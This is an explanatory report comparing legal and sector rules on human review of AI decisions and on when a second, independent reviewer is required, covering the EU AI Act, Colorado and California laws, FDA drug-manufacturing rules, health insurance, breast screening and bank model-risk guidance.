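The AI Act's two-person rule, in Article 14(5), applies to remote biometric identification. This means identifying people without their active involvement, usually from a distance, by comparing their faces or other biometric data with a database. The rule covers a camera that compares shoppers with a list of banned customers, if other laws allow the shop to use it. It does not cover an airport gate that compares a traveller with her passport, because the gate only verifies that she is who she claims to be.

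The rule prohibits the deployer, the organisation using the system, from taking any "action or decision" based on an identification until people have checked it. "Action" is broader than "decision". For example, a shop that sends a guard to follow a customer has acted, even if it hasn't yet decided to throw him out.

At least two natural persons must have "separately verified and confirmed" the match. Both must examine it and agree, so either can stop the action by refusing to confirm. A second algorithm can't replace either person. Each must also have the competence, training and authority for the task, which would exclude a new guard who has never compared faces and is afraid to contradict the control room.

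The rule applies only once the system has identified someone, so it protects people only against false matches. If the system fails to recognise a banned customer, there is no identification for a reviewer to confirm. That limit is sensible for face recognition, since a false match can lead a guard or police officer to stop an innocent person. If the drug company put two reviewers on the 1,850 flagged reports and none on the rest, it would likewise miss any reports the system had wrongly left unflagged.

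Article 14(5) of the AI Act requires the two people to check the match "separately", which is a weaker word than "independently". Under the Act's introductory text, they can belong to the same organisation, one of them can be the person operating the system, and the system's automatic logs may be enough to record both checks. The article does not expressly require a blind review, so the second person may be able to see the AI's match and the first person's confirmation before looking at the photographs. An organisation could therefore follow the wording even if the second check added little to the first.

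Formally, the rule governs the system's design. The provider, usually the company that sells the system, must build in measures that ensure the double check or specify measures for the deployer to carry out. The deployer must then use the system according to its instructions. If a shop's software lets one guard confirm a match and act on it, the shop therefore has reason to complain to the supplier as well as to retrain the guard.

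The exception for public authorities could be large. The double check does not apply to systems for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. The exemption has to come from a law, so a police chief can't waive the check herself. But police and border forces are obvious users of face recognition, so national parliaments could remove the second person from much of the work for which the rule seems most useful.

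Even where they do, the Act forbids the police to take a decision with an adverse legal effect on someone based solely on the output of remote biometric identification, whether the system works live or on recorded footage. An officer needs something besides the match, though the Act does not require a second officer to agree.

### Oversight without a fixed number of reviewers

The AI Act requires human oversight of other high-risk systems, including many that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness, but doesn't set a number of reviewers. Article 14(4) requires these systems to enable their overseers, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to understand the system's capacities and limitations, watch for malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system safely.

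Article 14 of the AI Act requires that people be enabled to oversee the system, so the drug company could give a recruiter a screen on which she can override any score, and train her to use it, without requiring her to read every application. The amount of oversight required depends on the risks, the system's autonomy and the context. The ICO's test is stricter on this point, because it applies to each decision separately. The AI Act doesn't replace the GDPR, so a company in the EU that relied on Article 14's looser oversight for rejections would still have to satisfy the GDPR's Article 22.

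The overseers must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the article names. This requirement is probably the weakest on the list, because the clinicians in the knee-scan experiment received a warning and training and still didn't notice the bias in their own work.

Article 26(2) requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. Of these, the Polish job centres and the Robodebt offices most obviously lacked support. An employer who gives a recruiter one afternoon to review 400 scored applications has arguably failed to provide it, although the Act sets no limit on caseloads.

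None of these duties for high-risk systems applies yet. They were due in August 2026 for most of the uses the Act lists as high-risk, including remote biometric identification, recruitment and credit scoring. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that an amending law, in force since 27 July, had delayed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date applies to the listed uses, and so to the two-person rule, while the later one applies to AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws, such as machinery and medical devices.

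### Colorado: a human review after a refusal

A rejected applicant in Colorado will be able to ask for a person to reconsider the decision, even if a person took part in making it. The right comes from Senate Bill 26-189, which the governor signed in May 2026 to replace a 2024 AI law. According to the official summary, the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), the Act applies to technology that processes personal data and produces output, such as scores, rankings or classifications, that materially influences a decision about an individual in education, employment, housing, finance, insurance, health care or essential public services.

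A company isn't exempt from Colorado's Act just because a human reviewed the AI output in the original decision. The law firm Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner (BCLP) emphasises to employers in *Colorado's Updated AI Law* (2026) that the Act covers outputs that were more than a trivial factor in a decision, with no general exception for those a human reviews. Under the new rules, the state will also presume that an output mattered if the decision-maker saw it. A company that gives its recruiter a meaningful part in each rejection owes applicants no further review under the UK's Articles 22A to 22D, but it may have to provide a second human review in Colorado.

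The Act still has large gaps. It generally exempts organisations covered by HIPAA, the federal health-privacy law, according to Mondaq's *Colorado’s Interim Draft ADMT Rules* (2026), a lawyers' alert from October. HIPAA covers most US health insurers, so a patient whose insurer refuses to fund an operation will usually have to rely on other laws. The state's Department of Law also maintains that the Act doesn't apply to state and local government, even though public benefits are on the Act's list of subjects. The Act also excludes fraud prevention, whereas the ICO uses a bank account frozen on suspicion of fraud as an example of a decision that can be significant.

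#### What the reviewer must do

According to ColoradoBiz, a business magazine, a reviewer under the Act must have the authority to approve, modify or override the decision. The reviewer must also be trained for the task, consider the relevant evidence available and not simply default to the AI's output. This test is close to the ICO's list, but it applies after the refusal rather than before.

The Department of Law adopted rules on 19 November 2026, after an August draft and an October revision. *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026), a recruiting newsletter, quotes the adopted requirement that AI "may not assist" in the human review. The company must confirm a request within 10 days and finish the review within 45.

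The ban on AI help goes further than anything in the European laws. It stops a company from using a second model to check the first and having a person sign the result. It does not obviously stop the reviewer from seeing the original AI output. She mustn't default to that output, but she may presumably look at it, and the applicant's notice will often have told her about it anyway. Experiments in which people judged cases with and without AI suggest that she would catch more errors if the company hid the original score until she had reached her own view, and nothing in these accounts of the rules prevents that.

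How far the reviewer must be from the original decision is less clear. The August draft reinforced the independence of the review process and the authority to override an adverse outcome, according to the law firm Ogletree Deakins (2026). National Law Review's *Colorado’s AI Rules Come Into Focus* (2026) notes that the October draft allowed reviewers from inside or outside the company. Neither Staney's account of the adopted rules nor ColoradoBiz's description of the statutory test mentions separation from the original decision-maker. A company that appoints a different person, from outside the original decision-maker's chain of command, should have enough separation on any reading. A small employer with one hiring manager may find that hard.

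#### When a company can decline

Colorado's statute entitles people to a review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", a phrase it left undefined. National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) lists factors from the adopted rules, including the potential harm to the consumer, the cost of the review, its technical feasibility and the availability of qualified staff. A company that declines a review must support its decision with specific evidence, so a general claim that reviews are expensive isn't enough.

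The factor for qualified staff could reward a company for replacing its experienced recruiters with software, because it would then have fewer people able to review the software's decisions and could offer that as a reason to refuse a review. The potential harm to the applicant would count against the company, and a regulator might have little sympathy for a shortage the company had created. How much weight each factor carries won't be clear until the state or a court has dealt with real refusals.

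#### How long a review can take

Suppose the drug company rejects an applicant on 4 January 2027. It has 30 days to send her a notice explaining the AI system's role, so she may not learn about that role until 3 February. If she asks for a human review that day, the company has until 20 March to finish it. The company will probably have filled the job by then, so a reviewer who concludes that she should have had an interview may be unable to offer her one.

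Delay is the main drawback of reviewing after the refusal, but it is less damaging for a loan or an insurance policy, because the company can still approve it in March. The advantage is that the reviewer spends time only on cases where somebody suspects an error, instead of searching thousands of decisions for a few wrong ones. The notice helps because people can't challenge a score they have never heard of, but it goes only to those with an adverse outcome. An applicant whom the AI system scored too high has no reason to complain, so a right to a review would not expose that error.

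#### Whether the rules are in force

The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but enforcement may start later. Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (27 November 2026) sets out the steps left before the rules are final. The attorney general must issue a formal opinion on the rules, the opinion and the rules then go to the secretary of state, and the rules become final 20 days after publication. They were not yet final when Staney wrote about them on 3 December.

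A lawsuit by the AI company xAI could delay or prevent enforcement. Under a federal court order, the attorney general can't enforce the Act until 14 days after the court rules on xAI's motion to block it. According to Moore & Van Allen, xAI has 28 days from the adoption of the rules to file that motion, which would run to 17 December, but it might not file at all.

Only the attorney general can enforce the Act, which creates no new right for individuals to sue. Until 2030, the attorney general must give a company 60 days to fix a violation, if it can be fixed, before taking action. An applicant whose request for a review goes unanswered in January will therefore have no quick way to enforce the right to one.

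### California: enough human involvement ends the duty

California's regulations on automated decisions start to bind businesses on the same day as Colorado's Act, but the two have "vastly different thresholds", according to *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026). California's regulations cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. A business substantially replaces human decision-making if it uses the technology's output to make a decision without human involvement, a term the regulations define.

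The human decision-maker must know how to interpret and use the output, review and analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis. If she meets all these conditions, the system does not legally count as automated decision-making technology, and the business doesn't have to give the notices or the right to opt out that would otherwise apply to a significant decision.

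So if the drug company's recruiter reads each applicant's AI score, CV and work samples, and can ignore the score, California's rules don't cover the system. Colorado's very likely still do, because the score was one of the things she considered. A company that hires in both states could follow Colorado's procedure everywhere, or run two procedures for the same software.

California's definition has an advantage over the ICO's criteria because it explicitly requires the reviewer to analyse relevant information besides the output. It has no equivalent of the ICO's warning about spot checks, but a business would struggle to argue that a human made a decision nobody looked at.

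Businesses that let the technology decide can avoid offering an opt-out for a decision if they let people appeal it to a human reviewer with the authority to overturn it. The reviewer must consider the technology's output, other relevant information and whatever the person appealing submits. As under the GDPR, a company can have a human review the case before or after the decision.

When a law exempts decisions that involve a person, companies have an incentive to make the human review a token one, because they save money by claiming the exemption and save more if the reviewer works quickly. The regulator then has to distinguish token reviews from substantive ones, usually long afterwards. Colorado's approach weakens this incentive, because the company owes the applicant a notice and, where reasonable, a review even if its recruiter did careful work. It may also weaken the reason to do careful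 work, since that work no longer removes these duties.

The table compares what each law requires. "Independence" in the table means any separation the law requires between the reviewer and either the AI's output or the original decision-maker.

| Law | Trigger | Timing | Reviewers | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Solely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects | Before the decision, or on request afterwards where a contract or consent permits automation | One | Authority and competence to change the decision; no separate person |
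| UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22D | Significant decision without meaningful human involvement | Before the decision takes effect, or on request afterwards as a safeguard | One | Discretion and authority in every case (ICO draft); no separate person |
| AI Act, Article 14(5), from 2 December 2027 | Match from remote biometric identification | Before any action or decision | At least two, unless a law on policing, borders or asylum removes the requirement | Separate checks; no blind review, and both may work for the same organisation |
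| AI Act, Articles 14(4) and 26(2), from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | Use of a high-risk system | While the system is in use, not necessarily case by case | No fixed number | Ability to disregard or reverse the output |
| Colorado, SB 26-189, from 1 January 2027, enforcement on hold | Adverse outcome that an AI output materially influenced | After the refusal, on request, within 45 days | One, in addition to anyone who took part in the original decision | No AI help and no defaulting to the output; separation from the original decision-maker unclear |
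| California, from 1 January 2027 | Significant decision without sufficient human involvement | Before the decision, which takes the system out of scope, or on appeal instead of an opt-out | One | Analysis of other relevant information and authority to change the decision |

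## When do sector rules require a second reviewer?

Some industries had two-person rules long before they used AI. In a US medicines factory, a second person must check certain steps in every batch. In most European breast screening, two people read every mammogram. A US health insurer usually needs a clinician to refuse coverage on medical grounds, and a second one only if the patient appeals. In banking, whether a loan needs a second reviewer depends on the country, the size of the loan and the bank's own policy.

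### Medicines manufacture: a machine can do the work but not the check

Workers in a medicines factory classify ingredients as the right ones, weights as correct and finished batches as fit to sell. The US rules for this work are in Part 211 of Title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) enforces them. When someone weighs out an ingredient, a second person must examine each container to make sure that the quality control unit has released the ingredient, the weight matches the batch record and the container is properly identified (Code of Federal Regulations, 2021). When someone adds the ingredient to the batch, a second person must verify that too.

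Some of these steps need only one person instead of two when they are automated. Section 211.68(c), under *Automatic, mechanical, and electronic equipment* in the eCFR (the government's online edition of its regulations), lets equipment perform a step if one person checks that it was done properly. The company must also routinely calibrate, inspect or check the equipment under a written programme, and check the accuracy of input and output data. The exception covers only the steps listed in the section.

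| Step | People needed without automation | People needed with automation |
|---|---|---|
| Weighing or measuring ingredients | Two | One, to check |
| Adding ingredients to the batch | Two | One, to check |
| Calculating how much product the batch yielded | Two | One, to check |
| Cleaning and maintaining equipment | Two | One, to check |
| Preparing the master production record | Two | Two |
| Testing in the laboratory | Two | Two |

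The master production record lists a medicine's ingredients, quantities and production instructions. eCFR's *Master production and control records* requires one person to prepare and sign it and a second to independently check and sign it. Section 211.68(c) lets automated equipment replace one of the two people for certain steps, but this isn't one of them, so two people are still required when software drafts the record.

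According to FindLaw's copy of the rule, laboratory records must include the signatures of the person who did the test and a second person who reviewed the records. Manufacturers asked FDA to relax this requirement for automated tests. FDA declined because a person typically still starts the test and makes sure that the right equipment is working.

#### What FDA refused to automate

FDA added section 211.68(c) in 2008 to write down a policy it had followed for decades. The Federal Register (2008), the government's official journal, contains manufacturers' requests to go further and FDA's answers. One company wanted a bar code scanner, used to confirm that a worker has picked the right ingredient, to count as the second person. FDA accepted that such a system might be possible but wouldn't let it replace the human check. Another company wanted to use equipment to both perform and verify a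 step, and FDA refused that as well.

FDA held that verifying a machine's validated status doesn't replace checking its actual performance. The best argument against this came from a manufacturer that wanted validation, which means testing a system beforehand to show that it does its job, to count as the check. The manufacturer argued that validation was more reliable than having a person check the work as it happened. It may have been right on average, given how often people miss rare errors, but validation can't reveal a fault that starts after the testing.

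FDA's older policy guide, *CPG Sec. 425.500 Computerized Drug Processing*, covers batch records in which a machine is the "person" performing or checking a step. One manufacturer read the guide as permission to automate the checking. FDA rejected that reading in 2008, partly because a person still has to record the checks.

The remaining person doesn't normally have to repeat the machine's calculations by hand or watch it add each ingredient, and she can be the machine's operator. The manufacturer decides how closely and how often she checks, depending on the system. She will often have little evidence except the machine's own report that it worked. FDA accepts such reports as key evidence but expects the manufacturer to test their reliability from time to time, for example by checking that an alarm works or by testing the rinse water after an automatic cleaning cycle.

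This arrangement suits a scale better than an AI classifier. A working scale gives the right weight almost every time, so confirming that it works is good evidence that each weight is right. The fictitious drug company's sorting system misses 5% of serious reports even when it works as designed. If the company used a similar system to sort vials into "accept" and "reject", someone who checked only that the system was running properly would learn almost nothing about whether a particular vial was cracked.

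The quality control unit must also review all production records before the company releases a batch, according to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Production record review* (2019). Those records must identify whoever checked each significant automated step. Because the unit reviews paperwork, it can catch a missing signature or an unusual yield more easily than a wrong label that everyone accepted.

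#### AI-written records

FDA has applied Part 211 to AI-written documents. Its warning letter of 2 April, *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026), went to a Michigan homeopathic drug company that had used AI agents to write its product specifications, procedures and master production records. FDA objected that nobody had properly reviewed these documents for accuracy and compliance with the rules. It cited section 211.22(c), which makes the quality control unit responsible for approving or rejecting procedures and specifications, as Part 11 Solutions' *21 CFR Part 211 (cGMP)* sets out.

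The company had also distributed products without validating its manufacturing process. When inspectors raised this, the owner said she hadn't known about the requirement because the AI agent had never told her. Reading the AI's documents more carefully might not have helped, because a missing requirement is easy to overlook unless the reviewer knows the rules from another source.

If the company resumes production and uses AI for this work, FDA requires one authorised person from the quality unit to review and clear any AI output. A separate signature rule, which FDA didn't cite in the letter, requires two people for a master production record. A company that lets AI draft these records should therefore expect to need one person to take responsibility for the draft and another to check it independently.

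The letter was the fourth from FDA to mention AI, according to NutraIngredients' *FDA warning letter surrounding herpes products underscores potential misuse of AI* (2026). It is weak evidence of how FDA would treat a careful company, because inspectors also found insects and filth in the factory and the company had released products without testing them for microbes. The letter also concerned AI-written documents rather than AI classifications, though FDA's demand for human clearance covers "any output or recommendations" from an AI agent used for this work.

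### Europe's draft rules for AI in medicines factories

European regulators have drafted rules specifically for AI in medicines manufacture. The text is in *Annex 22* from the Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme (PIC/S), an international body of medicines inspectorates. It applies to AI models in critical uses, meaning those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. It covers only models that don't keep learning during use and always give the same output for the same input. Generative AI, including large language models, should not be used in critical applications. In other uses, a qualified person should always be responsible for making sure its outputs are suitable.

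The draft doesn't require two people to review each output. When a model supplies information for a human operator's decision, the company can test the model less thoroughly than one that decides alone. If it does, it has to keep records of the human review and describe the operator's responsibility. The operator may have to review or test every output, depending on how critical the process is and how well the company tested the model.

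Testing a model less because a person will review its output is risky, since people are bad at catching the model's errors. The draft partly addresses this by telling companies to monitor the operator's training and consistent performance, as they would for any manual process. That is better than requiring a signature, but a company would need to measure how many errors operators catch, because an operator who accepts every output is also performing consistently.

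Another safeguard requires a model to do at least as well as the process it replaces. A company that wants to replace a human inspector therefore has to find out how good the inspector was, which many companies probably don't know.

The draft has a two-person rule for building and testing a model. Staff who have had access to the test data shouldn't help train the same model, because they could tune it, even unintentionally, to do well on cases they have seen. If a company is too small to keep these people apart, someone who might have had access may work on training only when paired with a colleague who hasn't. The draft also calls for "very high" correctness in the test labels and suggests having several experts verify them independently. The regulators have thus focused mostly on independence before the model goes into use, when a single bad test could affect every later case.

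Annex 22 was still a draft in November 2026, according to Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI* (2026). According to Scilife, a software vendor, the public consultation ran from 7 July to 7 October 2025, and the European Medicines Agency (EMA) aims to give the European Commission a final text in the last quarter of 2026. GMP Publishing reports that the EMA has finished reviewing the comments. No adoption date is confirmed.

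The ban on generative AI in critical uses could change. Companies asked for more freedom during the consultation, and GMP Publishing's *Annex 22* says the EMA is reassessing the ban, with a workshop in summer 2026. If the final text allows language models, the rules on human review will matter more, because a model that gives different answers to the same question is harder to test in advance.

None of these manufacturing rules covers the fictitious company's sorting of side-effect reports. US drug-safety rules require a company to review such reports promptly, follow written procedures and report any reaction that is both serious and unexpected to FDA within 15 days. They don't require a second reviewer for any classification, so the company could lawfully have one person, or no one, check a report about a patient who nearly died, even if two people check a bag of powder during manufacturing.

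### Health insurance: a clinician for each refusal, another on appeal

Health insurers classify treatments as medically necessary or unnecessary, often before the patient receives them. In the United States, private insurers run Medicare Advantage, an alternative to the government's own Medicare plan that covers many older and disabled people. Federal regulations require a physician or another suitable health professional to review a request before a Medicare Advantage insurer refuses all or part of it as medically unnecessary. The reviewer must have expertise appropriate to the treatment, but doesn't have to share the treating doctor's specialty.

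Approvals do not need review by a clinician, so an insurer can let software approve the easy requests and send a clinician only the likely refusals. The clinician then never sees the treatments that the software wrongly approved. Exempting approvals is reasonable in a rule meant to protect access to care, since the insurer bears most of the cost of a wrong approval.

In February 2024, the federal Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) told insurers that they could use algorithms to assist with these decisions, but still had to base each one on the patient's medical history, the doctor's recommendations and the clinical notes. An algorithm's prediction of a suitable hospital stay, based on thousands of similar patients, couldn't by itself justify ending one patient's stay. CMS later proposed additional safeguards for AI but left them out of its April 2025 final rule, and the requirement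 for a clinician stayed in place.

A second person must review the case only if the insurer refuses and the patient appeals. If the patient doesn't appeal, only one clinician will have reviewed it. The person who reconsiders the decision must have taken no part in the original one, and must be a physician if the dispute is about medical necessity. If the insurer still refuses, it must send the case to an outside reviewer without waiting for the patient to ask. Other kinds of insurance have their own tests of who is independent enough to hear an appeal.

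#### State laws on AI refusals

California's SB 1120, in force since 1 January 2025, forbids AI and other software to deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, may decide whether care is medically necessary. That reviewer must consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's clinical history and individual circumstances. Software may help, but it must use information about the individual patient, not just group data.

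Because the law includes the word "delay," it covers more than who signs off on a decision. An insurer could arguably break it by using software that sends expensive requests to a slow queue, even if a physician eventually approves them all.

Other states have followed with different wording. A 2025 Texas law bars companies that review treatments for insurers from using an automated system to make an adverse determination, wholly or partly. Since July 2026, Arizona has required an insurer's medical director to review each refusal on medical grounds individually and to exercise independent medical judgement, without relying solely on anyone else's recommendation. Arizona's law comes closest to requiring a judgement uninfluenced by the AI's answer, but it doesn't require the insurer to hide that answer from the medical director, and one physician can satisfy it.

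These state insurance laws generally don't apply to Medicare Advantage or to employers that pay their workers' medical bills themselves, which leaves a large gap. In January 2026, CMS also started a trial in six states in which companies use AI to screen requests for certain treatments under the government's own Medicare plan. Licensed clinicians must make any refusal, but they work for companies that gain from refusals, because CMS pays the companies a share of the money their reviews save.

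All these laws address who decides, so a clinician who signs hundreds of refusals in an afternoon could appear to comply with most of them. Lawsuits against several insurers depend on whether a person exercised judgement in making their refusals.

### Breast screening: two readers for everyone

In breast screening, readers classify each mammogram as normal or as suspicious enough to recall the woman for more tests. The NHS programme and most organised programmes in Europe use double reading, in which two trained people assess every mammogram. If they disagree, a third reader or a panel decides the case (arbitration). European guidelines also favour double reading, with consensus or arbitration for disagreements.

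Because two people look at every image, the second reader can catch a cancer that the first one missed, but this takes a lot of reading. If 0.4% of the women in a programme have cancer, screening 1,000 women takes 2,000 readings to find at most four cancers.

Breast screening programmes differ on how separate the readers must be. Germany's rules require two independent readings, while NHS units have varied in whether the second reader can see the first one's opinion. US federal law requires a qualified physician to interpret a screening mammogram but doesn't require a second reader. One radiologist usually reads the image, often with software that marks suspicious areas, so most American clinics have no second reader for AI to replace.

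#### Can AI replace one of the readers?

Some European breast screening programmes already allow AI to do part of the second reader's work. In 2023, after a trial, the Capio Sankt Göran hospital in Stockholm began using AI in place of one of the two radiologists who read each mammogram. In the Copenhagen region, AI has sorted mammograms since 2021, and those with a low score go to one reader instead of two. The NHS has been more cautious. In February 2025 the UK government announced EDITH, a trial planned to include nearly 700,000 women, to find out whether AI could safely take over some of the reading. Permission depends on the national or regional programme, so a hospital can't assume that an arrangement allowed in one programme is acceptable in another.

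Both arrangements save work, but they can miss cancers in different ways. If AI acts as one of the two readers, a radiologist still looks at every image and can do so before seeing the AI's result. A cancer goes undetected only if both miss it or arbitration wrongly dismisses it. If AI decides which images get a single reading, the remaining reader can infer from a low AI score that the breast is probably healthy, and may search less carefully unless the programme hides the score.

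Either way, AI has a role that FDA does not allow equipment to have in a medicines factory. The Stockholm system is one of two readers judging the same image. Section 211.68(c) lets a machine perform a task but never verify a person's work. AI's role is easier to defend in screening, where researchers can compare pairs of human readers with human-AI pairs on thousands of women, and several large trials have had encouraging results. FDA made its decision in 2008, mostly with scales, mixers and cleaning machines in mind.

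### Banking: two approvals for large loans

Banks classify borrowers as likely or unlikely to repay. Many banks require two people to approve a large loan, a practice known as the four-eyes principle, but whether the law requires this varies between countries.

Germany has one of the clearest rules. The 2024 version of the risk-management requirements from BaFin, its financial regulator, generally requires two votes in favour of a lending decision. One comes from the department that deals with customers and sells loans, and the other from a back-office department that doesn't. If the two disagree, the bank must refuse the loan or pass the decision to someone more senior. The second vote protects the bank against wrong approvals by staff who are too eager to lend.

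German banks may exempt lending they consider low-risk from the second vote. This usually includes standardised consumer loans, which are also the loans banks most often automate. As a result, two people will examine a company's application for €50 million, but an application for a €5,000 car loan may be decided without human review unless the GDPR gives the applicant a right to human intervention.

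US law usually lets a bank decide how many people must approve a loan, and the bank's directors set lending limits for individual officers and committees. But if a loan to one of the bank's own directors, senior executives or major shareholders is above certain amounts, a majority of the board must approve it in advance, and the borrower can't take part in the vote. This rule is meant to address conflicts of interest, and it still applies when the bank uses an AI score to assess the borrower.

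#### What SR 26-2 covers

The main US guidance on banks' use of models does not require human review of individual loans. In April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other banking regulators replaced guidance from 2011 with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which the Federal Reserve issued as SR 26-2. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which regulates national banks, announced the new guidance to them in *Model Risk Management* (2026). It covers complex quantitative models, including AI models that are neither generative nor agentic, so it applies to a typical credit-scoring model. It excludes simple arithmetic and fixed rules with no statistical or financial theory behind them.

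The guidance calls for "effective challenge", which means that objective experts critically examine a model and have enough independence and influence to get it changed. A second reviewer must meet similar requirements, but these experts examine the model as a whole. They could approve a model that wrongly refuses one good borrower in twenty if the bank considers that acceptable, and nobody would have to open the refused borrower's file.

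Checking a model's results against later outcomes, which the guidance also covers, doesn't solve this problem. The bank eventually finds out if a borrower defaults, but it normally never learns that an applicant it refused would have repaid. Like the drug company's 50 missed reports, wrong refusals stay hidden unless somebody deliberately looks for them.

SR 26-2 also lets the bank decide how separate its reviewers are. The regulators wrote that the quality of validation depends on the rigour of the review, not on the bank's organisational structure. German banks, by contrast, must separate the two voting departments. The American approach lets a small team review well without a second department, but makes it harder for an outsider to tell whether the challenge was independent.

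#### What SR 26-2 leaves out

The guidance excludes generative AI and agentic AI, which carries out tasks in several steps with some autonomy, because the regulators consider them new and fast-changing. If a bank used a language model to label business plans "low risk" or "high risk", the guidance wouldn't apply to those labels. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell explains that such tools are still subject to the general expectations for risk management and governance that apply to all banks. The regulators planned to ask the industry for information about AI but hadn't yet done so when CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) appeared in July.

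The guidance is also mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, although a smaller bank with many or complex models may find it relevant. It sets no enforceable standards, and regulators won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it. They can still act if poor management of models leads to a violation of law or to unsafe practices. To find out whether a colleague must confirm the AI's label, a loan officer will have to check the bank's own lending policy.

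### Which cases get a second person?

The strictest rules require a second reviewer for every case. Double reading applies to every mammogram, Part 211 to every batch at the steps it lists, and the EU's rule on face matches will apply to every identification unless a national or EU law exempts the authority. German banks need two votes for every loan above the level of risk they have set. Insurance rules require a second person only when a patient contests a refusal. Draft Annex 22, SR 26-2 and the drug-safety rules largely let the organisation decide how much case-by-case review to do, based on its assessment of risk.

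Much of this can be explained by whether the person affected would notice a mistake. A patient can't tell that a tablet contains the wrong dose, and a woman whose cancer the reader missed gets a reassuring letter, so a second person has to check without waiting for a complaint. A patient whose insurer refuses to cover an operation knows about the refusal and can object, though she may be too ill or tired to do so.

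By this reasoning, side-effect reports belong in the same category as tablets and mammograms. But no rule discussed here requires a second person to read them, so the drug company has to decide whether a second reviewer is worth the cost.

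## What makes a second reviewer independent?

A second reviewer is useful only if she can reach the right answer when the AI and the first reviewer have reached the wrong one. She is less likely to do that if she starts from their answer, works for the person who gave it or loses money by disagreeing. There are four kinds of independence she could have:

- independence of person: she didn't make the first decision and doesn't work for whoever did;
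- independence of organisation: she has a separate manager and a separate budget;
- independence of information: she judges the case before seeing the AI's label or the first reviewer's finding;
- independence of incentive: she loses nothing by disagreeing or by working slowly.

No single safeguard is enough to make a second reviewer independent. A colleague at the next desk is a different person, but she may read the first reviewer's finding before she reads the document. An outside firm has its own managers but may worry about losing the contract if it finds too many errors. Hiding the label from a reviewer doesn't help much if she knows her boss made the first decision and will soon see her answer. And the AI's label can sway a well-paid expert with no quota as easily as anyone else.

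Law, engineering and banking each have their own definitions of independence, and most of them cover only some of the four.

### A different person

eCFR's *Claims procedure*, the US rule on appeals against employee benefit plans, has one of the clearest definitions of who counts as a different person. When a patient appeals a health plan's refusal of a claim, the person who decides the appeal cannot be the one who refused the claim or that person's subordinate. The rule covers the health plans of employers that pay their workers' medical bills themselves, which state insurance laws mostly don't apply to.

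If the refusal involved a medical judgement, the person deciding the appeal must consult a health professional trained in the relevant field. The plan can't use a professional it consulted about the original refusal, or that professional's subordinate. The person deciding the appeal must not defer to the refusal and must consider everything the patient submits, including documents the first decision-maker never saw.

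Excluding subordinates makes sense because a junior employee who reverses her manager's decision may suffer for it. But the rule still lets a manager decide appeals against her own staff's refusals, even if she set the targets that led to them.

The rule also requires the reviewer to be separate from the person who made the first decision, but not from the software that person used. If software suggested the refusal and a clinician signed it, a different clinician could decide the appeal with the same suggestion on her screen. She would have to avoid deferring to the refusal, but such an instruction is hard to follow. The clinicians in the knee-scan experiment had been told not to rely completely on the AI, and they still gave up some of their own correct diagnoses.

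### A separate organisation

Engineers have thought more about organisational independence than lawyers have, because a company that builds a product has an interest in finding that it works. The main standard for checking software and other engineered systems is IEEE 1012, from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (current edition: IEEE, 2025). JDN's *Definition of IV&V*, from a Malaysian government site, describes independent verification and validation as work by an organisation that is technically, managerially and financially independent of the developer.

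Technical independence means that the checkers didn't build the product and that they form their own understanding of the problem it is meant to solve. Managerial independence means they choose what to examine and how, and can report their findings without the developer's permission. Financial independence means the developer doesn't control their budget.

Financial independence matters when work is late. The National Academies, which define independence as freedom to operate without interference or restraint, warn that critical deadlines and tight budgets can push managers into reducing independent checks. Suppose the head of drug safety at the fictitious drug company pays the second reviewers from her own budget. If her team falls behind, she can move the reviewers to other work for a month. Second reviews would then stop, even though nobody had told the reviewers what to conclude.

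IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems such as emergency shutdowns, adds that independence should increase with the possible harm. *Programmable Electronic Mining Systems* (Sammarco and Fries, 2003) adapts the standard's scale of independence for American mines.

| Injury expected if the safety system fails | Recommended assessor |
|---|---|
| Needs non-emergency treatment | Independent person |
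| Serious, needs emergency treatment | Independent person or independent department |
| Life-threatening | Independent department or third party |

For life-threatening failures, Sammarco and Fries advise against relying on an independent person from the same department. Their reasons for choosing a more independent assessor include new technology, greater complexity and a lack of service history, all of which would apply to many AI classifiers. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 keeps the progression from independent person to independent department to independent organisation, according to *Functional Safety Assessments*, a page from Yokogawa, which makes industrial control systems.

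Omron, another equipment maker, explains that an "independent organisation" can be a group within the same company if its management and resources are separate from those of the people responsible for the main development. A small company, however, may have to hire an outsider even to find an independent person.

These standards cover the assessment of whole systems, so applying them to the review of a single case is only an analogy. The idea of a scale transfers well, because a missed report of a fatal reaction deserves a more independent check than a misfiled report of a rash. But this scale ranks independence by who employs the assessor, not by what she has seen before she decides. A reviewer from an outside firm could rank at the top of the scale and still be anchored if her screen shows "non-serious" above every letter she opens.

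### A separate look at the evidence

The definition used by the US Department of Energy (DOE), which is responsible for many nuclear facilities, is closer to independence of information. DOE's *Guide to Good Practices for Independent Verification* defines independent verification as a check by a separate qualified person that an operation, or the position of a component, conforms to established criteria. DOE's *Assessing Independent Verification* adds that the check of a component's position is independent of the activities that established the position. For example, after one operator closes a valve, another goes to look at it instead of reading the first operator's log entry.

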